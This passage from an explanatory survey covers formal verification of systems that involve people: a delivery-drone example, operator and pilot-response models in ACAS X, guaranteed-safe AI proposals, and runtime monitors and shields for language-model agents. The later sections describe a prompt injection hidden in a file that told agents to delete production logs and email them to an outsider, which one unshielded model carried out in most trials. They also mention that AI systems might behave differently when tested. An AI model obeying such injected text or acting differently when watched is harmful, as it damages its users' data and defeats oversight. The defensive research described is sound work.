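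Suppose the drone can call a remote operator after a gusty reading. If the operator answers, the drone reaches the pad with probability 0.97. If nobody answers, the drone has lost time and battery charge, and it succeeds with probability 0.70. If the operator answers with probability a, calling succeeds with probability 0.70 + 0.27a. The long route succeeds with probability 0.9025, so calling is better only if the operator answers more than 75 percent of the time.

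The simplest model uses a fixed probability estimated from records. If the operator answered 20 of 25 past calls, the estimate is 0.8. Calling then succeeds with probability 0.916 and is the optimal choice in an ordinary MDP.

But 25 calls are weak evidence of the answer rate, whose 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.59 to 0.93. With a similar interval of 0.6 to 0.95, calling guarantees only 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.862, so the policy with the best robust value takes the long route. If 80 percent of calls were still answered as more were made, the analyst would need about 740 calls in total to show with Hoeffding's inequality that the true rate exceeds 0.75.

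In a third model, missed calls depend on a hidden trait, such as fatigue, attention or trust. Suppose the operator is attentive on two-thirds of shifts and answers 90 percent of calls, and is tired on the others and answers 60 percent. The average is still 0.8. The problem is a POMDP because the drone can't observe attention directly, but it can learn from earlier calls in the same shift. If the first call goes unanswered, the probability that the operator is attentive drops from 2/3 to 1/3 and the expected answer rate drops to 0.7, so the drone should take the long route after the next gusty reading. If the operator answers two calls and then misses one, the expected rate is still 0.76, and calling remains slightly better. Fitting such a model requires records that follow operators through whole shifts. The model's three numbers are also estimates, so a cautious analyst would put intervals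 around them, which makes the model a robust POMDP.

The last model makes no assumption about how often the operator answers. It treats the situation as a game in which the drone's policy has to work whatever the operator does. Since the operator might never answer, calling guarantees only 0.70. This model needs no behavioural data, but it needs a complete list of what the operator can do. If the operator could also take the controls and fly into a building, calling would guarantee nothing.

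| Model of the operator | Data needed | Success probability after calling | Choice after a gusty reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer rate of 0.8 | some past calls | 0.916 | call |
| Answer rate between 0.6 and 0.95 | some past calls and a confidence level | at least 0.862 | long route |
| Hidden attention | calls grouped by operator and shift | 0.916 at first, 0.889 after one missed call | call at first, long route after the missed call |
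| Adversary | a list of possible actions | at least 0.70 | long route |

### A surveillance drone and its operator

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models an operator first with fixed probabilities and then as an adversary. In the model, a drone flies between waypoints on a road network while the operator steers its camera. If an image is bad, the drone circles and the operator tries again. At some waypoints, called checkpoints, the operator also chooses the next road.

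In the first model, the operator gets a good image with probability 0.9 under a low workload and 0.8 under a high one. After ten tasks, fatigue multiplies both probabilities by 0.7. The operator also picks a road at each checkpoint with fixed probabilities. Combining this operator model with the drone's model gives an MDP with about 60,000 states, which PRISM can solve.

For a mission to three waypoints, the fastest plan averaged about 400 time units and 0.75 entries into danger zones. Avoiding the zones entirely took at least 1,040 time units. The operator's road preferences affected this trade-off more than the fatigue level did. An operator who always avoided the zones needed eight units of fuel to complete the mission, while one who was willing to enter them could complete it with five.

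These numbers only illustrate the method. Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators, so they made up values that follow trends in research on human performance. One study they cite found that people watching for rare signals responded less often after as little as three minutes, and that their response rate eventually levelled off at 70 to 80 percent of its initial value. If the delivery drone's operator answered 95 percent of calls at the start of a shift and this rate fell in the same way, it would level off between 67 and 76 percent, around the point where calling stops being worthwhile.

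In the second model, the operator may choose any road at a checkpoint, so on a mission to all six waypoints they could send the drone round the same three waypoints forever. Feng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the operator leaves each choice to the drone with some probability, which they think is easier to measure than a preference for particular roads. The adversarial model is much more pessimistic, with a worst-case expected time of about 3,500 units when the operator delegated no choices, compared with about 400 for the fastest plan under fixed probabilities.

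One proposed compromise is an admissible operating region, a set of probability distributions over the operator's choices. If the operator chooses among three roads, the set of all distributions forms a triangle, and each corner represents always taking one particular road. Records of real behaviour may justify a smaller triangle, and a fixed distribution is a single point. The region is the uncertainty set of a robust MDP, with the operator in the role of nature.

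The region also shows which data to collect next. An analyst finds the corner that limits the mission's performance most, studies how people behave in that situation, shrinks the region if the data allow it, and repeats the analysis. For the delivery drone, only the lower end of the interval from 0.6 to 0.95 affects the guarantee, so the analyst should study the conditions in which operators fail to answer.

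### Policies and models learned from people

A person can also supply the policy. In *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2018), a user steered an agent through randomly generated grids with fixed and moving obstacles. The user had a map of the fixed obstacles and the goal, but did not know the agent's exact position and could see obstacles only in neighbouring cells. The program counted how often the user chose each action for each observation and turned these frequencies into a randomised policy without memory, a technique called behaviour cloning.

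Carr and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that they needed 1,060 recorded choices for a precision of 0.05 at 99 percent confidence. They reduced this to 265 by treating similar situations as equivalent, such as an obstacle on the left and one on the right. Strictly, 1,060 choices are enough to estimate only one action probability, and the policy has a separate set of probabilities for each of up to 256 observations. But the final guarantee doesn't depend on this estimate, because PRISM verifies the resulting policy whether or not it imitates the user well.

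On a four-by-four grid, the first cloned policy reached the goal safely with probability 0.129. The program then identified the states that contributed most to the failures and prompted the user to play from those states. After three such rounds the probability was 0.799, and a fourth did not improve it. The best possible probability under full observability is 1, so the result may still be far from optimal.

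The user takes no part once the policy is finished, so the guarantee needs no assumption about how people will behave later. The method handled a ten-by-ten grid with 44,794 states in 28 minutes, while an early version of PRISM for POMDPs ran out of memory on a six-by-six grid. But PRISM's task was harder, because it had to find the best policy and the new method only had to verify one.

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) considers cases where a person and a program steer together, such as a wheelchair that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle.

 

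The method first records a user's commands in a simulator. It then builds a probabilistic model of the user through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the aims that would explain the user's choices. From this model, it computes a corrected policy that meets the specification, and it derives the program's share of the steering from that policy. The guarantee holds only while the user steers as they did in the simulator.

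Drivers raise the same difficulty, because the correctness of a driver-assistance system depends on the driver's actions as well as the controller's (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014, *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*). In 2013 the US road safety agency advised designers to consider how much time and awareness a driver needs to take back control safely. A model of this handover needs to include the whole distribution of response times, because the slowest drivers account for most of the risk.

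Some researchers limit the damage that a wrong model of a person can do. The 2024 seminar report by Jansen and colleagues describes a method by Karagulle and others that learns a user's driving preferences from choices between pairs of examples, but keeps the car within given traffic rules. A wrongly learned preference may therefore make the ride unpleasant without making the car break the rules. The researchers tested the method in two pilot studies with people in simulated traffic. At the same seminar, Jonathan DeCastro of the Toyota Research Institute presented human-centred applications as an open problem, noting that people both specify what a system should do and interact with it while it runs.

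### How ACAS X computes its advice

Since the mid-1990s, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners has issued advisories to pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. It doesn't fly the aircraft itself, so its designers had to model pilots' responses in detail. Its rules predict both flight paths on the assumption that the pilot responds after five seconds. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instructions, which contradicted the TCAS advisory.

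Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers computed from an MDP. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that gives vertical advice. A state consists of the two aircraft's difference in altitude, their vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until they are too close horizontally. The actions are the possible advisories, including none. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay.

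*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) describes an early pilot response model. In each second after a first advisory, a pilot who has not yet responded does so with probability 1/6. The average delay is five seconds, as in TCAS, but about 16 percent of delays last ten seconds or more.

The system minimises the expected penalty. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.01 for a first alert, 0.009 for strengthening an advisory and 0.01 for reversing one. Leaving aside the penalties for later advisories, a first alert is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point.

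The computation uses value iteration, working backwards one second at a time from the moment when the aircraft are too close horizontally. Climbing or descending doesn't affect horizontal motion, so the designers could use two small tables instead of a single one with about 345 billion states. The first table, with about 730,000 horizontal states, gives the probability of each possible time remaining before that moment. The second, with about 472,000 vertical states, gives the expected cost of every advisory for each remaining time. During flight, the system averages the costs over the possible times and picks the advisory with the lowest average.

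The resulting policy sometimes waits when both aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, because it is not yet clear whether the other aircraft will end up above or below. It also gives no advisory when it is too late for any manoeuvre to help.

Sensor noise turns the problem into a POMDP. ACAS X represents its belief as a set of weighted possible states and averages each advisory's cost over them. This method, called QMDP, is fast, but it assumes the state will be fully observable after one step, so it never chooses an action just to gather information.

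The early version also treats the pilot's compliance as hidden and infers it from the aircraft's vertical speed. In one simulated encounter, the system advised a descent and strengthened the advisory two seconds later. The pilot began to follow the stronger advisory after another three seconds, and ten seconds after that the system assigned a probability of 0.95 to compliance. The aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS issued its first advisory six seconds later than this system, and a near-collision followed.

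### What a wrong model of the pilot costs

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer computed one table for a pilot with a predictable response and two for pilots with random delays. When the system changes its advice, one random-delay pilot keeps following the old advisory until responding to the new one, while the other follows neither until then. They tested the tables and TCAS with all three kinds of pilot on half a million simulated encounters. The results below are near-collisions per 100,000 encounters.

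| Simulated pilot | Table for predictable pilot | Table for pilot who keeps following old advice | Table for pilot who drops old advice | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Random delay, keeps following old advice | 9.3 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 20.6 |
| Random delay, drops old advice | 14.0 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 26.9 |

The table for a predictable pilot had 142 percent more near-collisions when the pilot's delay was random and the pilot dropped old advice. The two tables that allowed for random delays varied much less. With the two randomly delayed pilots, they differed from each other by less than the typical standard error of about 10 percent. With the predictable pilot, the table for a pilot who keeps following old advice had 24 percent more near-collisions than the table for a pilot who drops it. Both tables alerted in about 13 percent of encounters, compared with 11.5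 percent for the predictable pilot's table and 47.5 percent for TCAS.

This experiment shows that modelling variation in the delay can matter more than getting every detail of it right. But all three pilots were invented, and each responds if an advisory lasts long enough. None of the models covers a crew that deliberately follows a controller instead of the advisory, as happened at Überlingen.

### What formal analyses found

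von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, rebuilt an early version of ACAS X from published descriptions and verified it. The model had about 4.8 million states. PRISM could load a simplified version but not analyse it in reasonable time, so they wrote their own program, which saves memory by storing values for only one second at a time.

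From the worst starting position, the probability of a near-collision was 6.92 in 10,000. If the pilot always reacted immediately, it was 2.3 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower. Almost all of the calculated risk therefore came from late or missing responses, so the calculation is reliable only if its model of those responses is. When the pilot reacted immediately, the most likely near-collision required the other aircraft to change its vertical speed twice, at exactly the wrong moments.

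The analysis also found behaviour that could confuse a pilot. In one case, the system advised a climb for two seconds, withdrew the advice and then ordered a descent. It may have done this because withdrawing an alert and issuing a new one carried a smaller penalty than reversing the first. The system could also stop giving advice shortly before a likely collision, although the probability of reaching such a situation was at most 0.3 percent from any starting position.

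Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found that dividing altitudes and speeds into a finer grid of states, with the same costs, led to fewer alerts and more near-collisions, because the optimiser used the extra precision to avoid alerts. They had expected a finer grid to make the system safer. The grid also affects verification. The estimate of one controller's average risk was 4.9 in 10,000 on a moderately fine grid, 2.9 in 10,000 on a much finer one, and about 2.5 in 10,000 in almost 39 million simulations without a grid. These averages come from encounters chosen to make a collision likely, so they do not describe ordinary flights.

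Another kind of analysis avoids probabilities. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used a theorem prover to determine the positions and speeds from which an advisory is safe under precisely stated assumptions. They compared this result with a version of the real system and found cases where the system's advice conflicted with the theorem. A longer version, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, extends the proof to advisories that follow an earlier one.

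Such a proof covers every trajectory its assumptions allow, but the early proofs assumed that the other aircraft flew at constant horizontal and vertical speed. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer criticise this restriction and instead model the encounter as a game, to account for unpredictable decisions by the other aircraft and reactions by the pilot.

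### From a table to an approved system

The regulators' evidence for ACAS X came from simulations and flight tests as well as formal analysis. Engineers built statistical models of encounters from nine months of American radar data and spent 15 months alternating between simulation and adjustment. They flew 279 scripted encounters to check the simulator and collect pilots' reactions, then ran a nine-month evaluation in ordinary airspace. Both kinds of flight test led to changes. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues argue in *Modelling and Simulation of Intrinsic Uncertainties in Validation of Collision Avoidance Systems* that existing validation methods reflect sensor noise and variation in pilots' performance only to a limited extent.

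A proof about the optimised table does not cover everything in the final system. During flight, the system adds costs that are hard to include in the MDP, for instance to suppress advice to descend near the ground. It also coordinates with the other aircraft, telling it not to climb if it should descend.

By October 2025, the version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, had an international technical standard, and the US aviation regulator had issued instructions for manufacturers. Regulations still required TCAS, and the two systems will operate side by side for years. Other versions serve drones, and ACAS Xr is meant to protect helicopters. Katz and colleagues illustrate the need for ACAS Xr with the January 2025 collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington, in which TCAS performed as intended.

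### When people adapt to the system

Pilots can change their behaviour once a system is in use, just as a spacecraft operator may lose faith in a system after false alarms. Katz and colleagues warn that unnecessary alerts can make pilots distrust later ones, but the MDP behind ACAS X treats the probability that a pilot responds as fixed.

The same could happen to the delivery drone. Suppose the operator answered 80 percent of calls during a trial in which the drone called on 10 percent of flights. Suppose also that the answer rate falls by four percentage points for each additional 10 percent of flights on which the drone calls. A policy of calling after every gusty reading leads to calls on 38 percent of flights, which lowers the answer rate to about 69 percent. Calling then succeeds with probability 0.886, so the long route would have been better.

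More data from the trial would make this worse. After 740 calls, the interval would run from 0.75 to 0.85 and exclude the rate that the new policy causes. The wide interval from 0.6 to 0.95 includes that rate only by luck, since nobody chose its width to allow for adaptation.

Feng and colleagues use a larger admissible region, which protects the plan against unknown or changing behaviour but worsens its guaranteed performance. Deciding how much larger the region has to be requires a judgement about people, because the existing records are not enough to determine it. Alternatively, the designer can add the cause of the change in behaviour to the model. If the drone's state includes the number of recent calls, the policy can learn to ration them. With the numbers above, it would do best to call after about three in ten gusty readings. But the designer then needs to know how the answer rate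 depends on the number of calls, which requires a trial that varies that number.

Aviation also tries to keep people's behaviour close to what the model assumes. ACAS X penalises alerts and reversals, which limits the advice most likely to erode trust. Pilots' procedures give its advisories priority over a controller's instructions, and controllers must stop directing an aircraft once they know its pilot is following an advisory. Training and rules cannot ensure that everyone complies, but they make a disagreement like the one at Überlingen less likely.

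Finally, the people responsible can keep monitoring the system in use. TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast every advisory to climb or descend, and regulators and researchers collect these messages to look for problems. TCAS records helped the developers of ACAS X reduce unwanted alerts, and developers can replace the ACAS X table without rewriting the software. Monitoring can reveal that pilots have begun to respond more slowly than assumed in the model, but only after they have flown with the system for some time.

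## Could such guarantees extend to general-purpose AI agents?

ACAS X chooses among a few advisories, and its designers could describe an encounter with a handful of measured quantities. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a request in plain English, calls a tool such as a file system or an email account, reads the result and chooses the next call. The same agent may repair software and answer customers, so no engineer can list every situation it will face. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could prove such a system safe.

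### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently powerful or risky AI should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the drone, the world model is the interval MDP, the specification is the required success probability of 0.9, and the verifier is robust value iteration.

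The evidence may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. The specification should express risk limits that society has set, ideally by collective deliberation. Under the proposal, developers can build the AI system in any way, and nobody needs to understand its inner workings.

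Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing insufficient because testers can miss serious failures. Although ChatGPT had been evaluated for months, users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

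They rank possible world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | the intuitions of a pool of human judges |
| 2 | learned causal models, tested against models made by people | natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | handwritten, for limited properties |
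| 4 | models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | logic that relies on neural networks for some concepts |
| 5 | none, because the specification holds in every possible world | parts written by AI and audited by people |
| 6 | | handwritten, for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in every context |

The drone's specification is at level 3. A general-purpose assistant would need one much further down the table.

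### What ARIA has funded

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt led by the proposal's supporters to put these ideas into practice. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in 2027. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

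The programme has since given up part of that plan. In May 2026, its new director, Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning branch and moved its £18 million to tools that fleets of AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs. The first application is cybersecurity, for which ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an open funding call.

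The same list contains more than a dozen theory projects, some already closed. Alessandro Abate leads one on the formal certification of AI agents, and Radu Calinescu leads another on modelling, verifying and synthesising systems that involve chance. Many others develop mathematical languages for world models. Two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining stability proofs for separate components. Ammann defines success as credible demonstrations on systems of real consequence, and the tools that make them possible. As of May 2026, some of the money for applications was still unallocated, and Ammann's account of the programme included no finished demonstration.

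### Can anyone model the open world?

ARIA avoids the critics' main objection by starting with software. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it would be very hard to collect data on initial conditions accurately enough for a strong guarantee. A talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point about biology, where the function of much human RNA is still unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

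People are at least as hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and interpretable, and suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead. With such a model of its operator, the drone could still guarantee a success probability of 0.70 after a call, but only because the worst the operator could do was fail to answer. A chatbot's user has many more options, and if the model allows for a user who will use any answer for a harmful purpose, only a chatbot that never answers can pass verification.

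Specifying what the agent must do is a separate problem. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to identify beliefs in a neural network. Designers can replace "harm" with something easier to define, such as deleting a file outside a given folder, but the guarantee then covers only the substitute.

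Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification over n steps will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.90 over 100 steps but only 0.37 over 1,000. Using the bound requires justifying the value of ε, and in a new situation there may be no data to do so.

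They also argue that an AI system is dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a safety proof has to cover every route that might lead to harm, while a plan needs only one route that works. The system's knowledge of the world may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

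Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over an informal argument because other people can check the assumptions for mistakes. But explicit assumptions can still be false, so the critics are right that proving a property of the model does not yet prove that it holds in the world.

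These objections are weaker when the task is narrow or the guarantee is modest. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that an agent violates a security policy when the tools that enforce it are unreliable. Suppose private data leak only if a detector misses them (probability 0.05) and a filter then fails to remove them (probability 0.04). If the failures are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.002. But one oddly formatted document might defeat both tools, and if the failures can be correlated, the probability could be as high as 0.04. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute upper bounds that hold for any correlation. The result covers only the specified policy and depends on the measured failure rates, but it needs no model of what the recipient does with the data.

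### When proofs become cheap

The effort of writing proofs used to be a major obstacle. Ammann cites seL4, an operating system core with a machine-checked proof. Verified components like it withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of proving such software correct has grown steeply with its size.

AI is now removing much of this obstacle. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

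A reader can trust the result without reading all 17 million lines, provided they trust the checker and confirm that the theorem expresses the intended claim. Confirming this is comparatively easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which has had a precise statement since 1859, but harder for an AI agent, because nobody has precisely stated what it means for an agent to do no harm.

As a result, the world model and the specification will probably limit what anyone can guarantee more than the proof will. This is an inference, and no study has measured it. Ammann similarly expects that as verification scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". AI can help with those too, for example by writing candidate models as programs that people can inspect. But a proof checker cannot test whether a model matches the world. The drone's operator still needs about 1,300 test flights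 to show that the short route reaches 0.9, however easy the proof becomes.

### Learning a Markov chain from an agent's record

Verification is easiest when the model is already known. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model as the policy for a given MDP. The language model chooses each action from the current state alone, so the model checker Storm can check the induced Markov chain exactly. If nobody can write the model by hand, it might be possible to learn one from records of agents at work.

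Real agents rarely come with an MDP. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns one while the agent runs and checks it at the same time. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) also learns from the logs how to group situations into states, and *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to help with the grouping.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed results for a simulated household robot controlled by the small language model GPT-4o-mini. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the program estimates the transition probabilities between states from 30 recorded runs per task. PRISM then calculates the probability of staying safe from each state. If it falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the robot or adds a warning to the language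 model's prompt.

| Response to predicted danger | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the harm mainly by keeping most tasks from being completed, and at least 87 percent of runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task. Warnings balanced safety and task completion much better. In a second test, on a driving simulator whose software does not use a language model, the monitor predicted violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead without false alarms. Its longest advance warning was 38.7 seconds, but at that threshold it also raised an alarm on every safe run.

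The data from Wang and colleagues do not support a formal guarantee. Their PAC analysis requires between 530 and 100,000 runs per household task to estimate the probability of safety to within 0.1 at 95 percent confidence. They used 30 runs per task, and state that they wanted to test whether the warnings were useful, not to certify the models. Thirty runs without a violation would still be compatible with a violation rate of 9.5 percent.

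More runs would solve only part of the problem. The analysis assumes that the chosen facts contain everything relevant to what happens next, but a language model's next action can depend on its whole transcript. For example, the stove may be on and the robot in the kitchen in two runs, but somebody may have asked the robot to fetch a parcel in only one of them. A warning from the monitor also changes the transcript, so a chain learned from unmonitored runs may not describe how the robot behaves after a warning.

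*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests whether a Markov chain fits an agent's records before using it to predict success. One test compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success, and another checks whether the previous state helps to predict the next one when the current state is known. Only the second test detected the poor fit on 15 artificial data sets from a process with a two-step memory, and it rejected the Markov chain on all 15.

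In the main experiment, the program learned from 200 runs of each of seven agent frameworks. Its predictions of the probability of success within any number of steps were off by at most 0.053 on 200 new runs. The frameworks are named after real systems such as AutoGPT, but a simulator generated all the runs from Markov chains. The experiment therefore shows that the program can recover a Markov chain when there is one but, as the paper acknowledges, not that real agents behave like Markov chains. The memory test may also miss cases where an agent responds to something after a long delay, such as an instruction it read 50 steps earlier.

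### Modelling the tools instead of the agent

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) learn only how the tools respond, so they do not need to predict the language model. A file system, for example, carries out a deletion the same way whoever requests it. A shield between the agent and the tools then allows only certain calls in each state, and it always allows the agent to halt and hand over to a person.

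To bound the risk, they assume that the agent makes the worst permitted choice every time. In the drone's robust MDP, the agent tried to succeed and nature tried to stop it. Here both try to cause harm:

V_new(s) = max over permitted calls a of ( max over distributions p in U(s, a) of [ sum over next states s′ of p(s′) × V_old(s′) ] )

V is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after a halt. U(s, a) is an L1 ball around the observed frequencies. If the log contains too few trials of a call, U(s, a) contains every distribution over the outcomes the engineer listed as possible. After T rounds, V bounds the probability of harm within T calls. The program starts with a shield that allows every call, then forbids calls one at a time until this bound is within the chosen risk budget. The bound holds with the stated confidence for any agent behind the shield, so an operator can replace the language model without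 repeating the calculation.

The number of trials used for each call must be fixed before anyone sees the log, which avoids the errors that Kueffner and colleagues found in procedures that check the data repeatedly. On a small grid with known probabilities, the true worst-case risk was within the bound for all 200 simulated logs.

Their more realistic test is a simulated file system in which an agent may change a protected directory only after receiving confirmation. The log contained 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. One shield treated the observed frequencies as exact, so it certified a risk of zero and forbade nothing. An adversarial agent then caused harm every time. The robust shield treated untried calls as potentially harmful. It forbade only 4 of 96 combinations of state and call, and the adversary caused no harm.

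Baheri and Wei then put the scripted agent and three small open-weight language models, each at two randomness settings, behind the shield. In about a quarter of the 150 runs per agent, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them to an outsider. The largest language model carried out 31 of 39 such attacks without the shield and none with it, and completed as many tasks either way. No agent caused harm in any of the 1,050 shielded runs, which by the rule of three puts the average rate of harm below 0.3 percent.

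Of these attempts, this one best matches the guarantee to the data, but the log supplies only part of the evidence. The engineer still has to choose the facts that define a state and list every possible outcome of each call, and the guarantee fails if the list omits an outcome. Baheri and Wei could be sure their list was complete because they built the simulated file system themselves, but an engineer working with a real company's software could not be.

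The tools' responses must also satisfy the Markov assumption. A statistical test found no violation in the file system, and it detected one when Baheri and Wei removed the fact recording whether the agent had received confirmation. But the test is too coarse to justify a small risk budget. If the outcome probabilities of a call can vary with the history by a total of η, the risk over T calls can rise by up to Tη/2. Over the file system's ten calls, a variation of 0.01 could use up the entire budget of 0.05, while chance alone could produce differences of up to 0.20 in the test. Baheri and Wei therefore write that the test can rule out a choice of facts but never certify one.

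The method also excludes environments that respond differently to different agents, as might happen when a colleague approves requests. It needs a finite list of tool calls, grouped finely enough to separate dangerous calls from safe ones. This is practical for six file operations, but an agent with a command line can delete the same file in too many ways to list. The certificate remains valid after a change of language model only if the tools, permissions and definition of harm stay the same, and users of a general-purpose agent change these whenever they connect it to another account.
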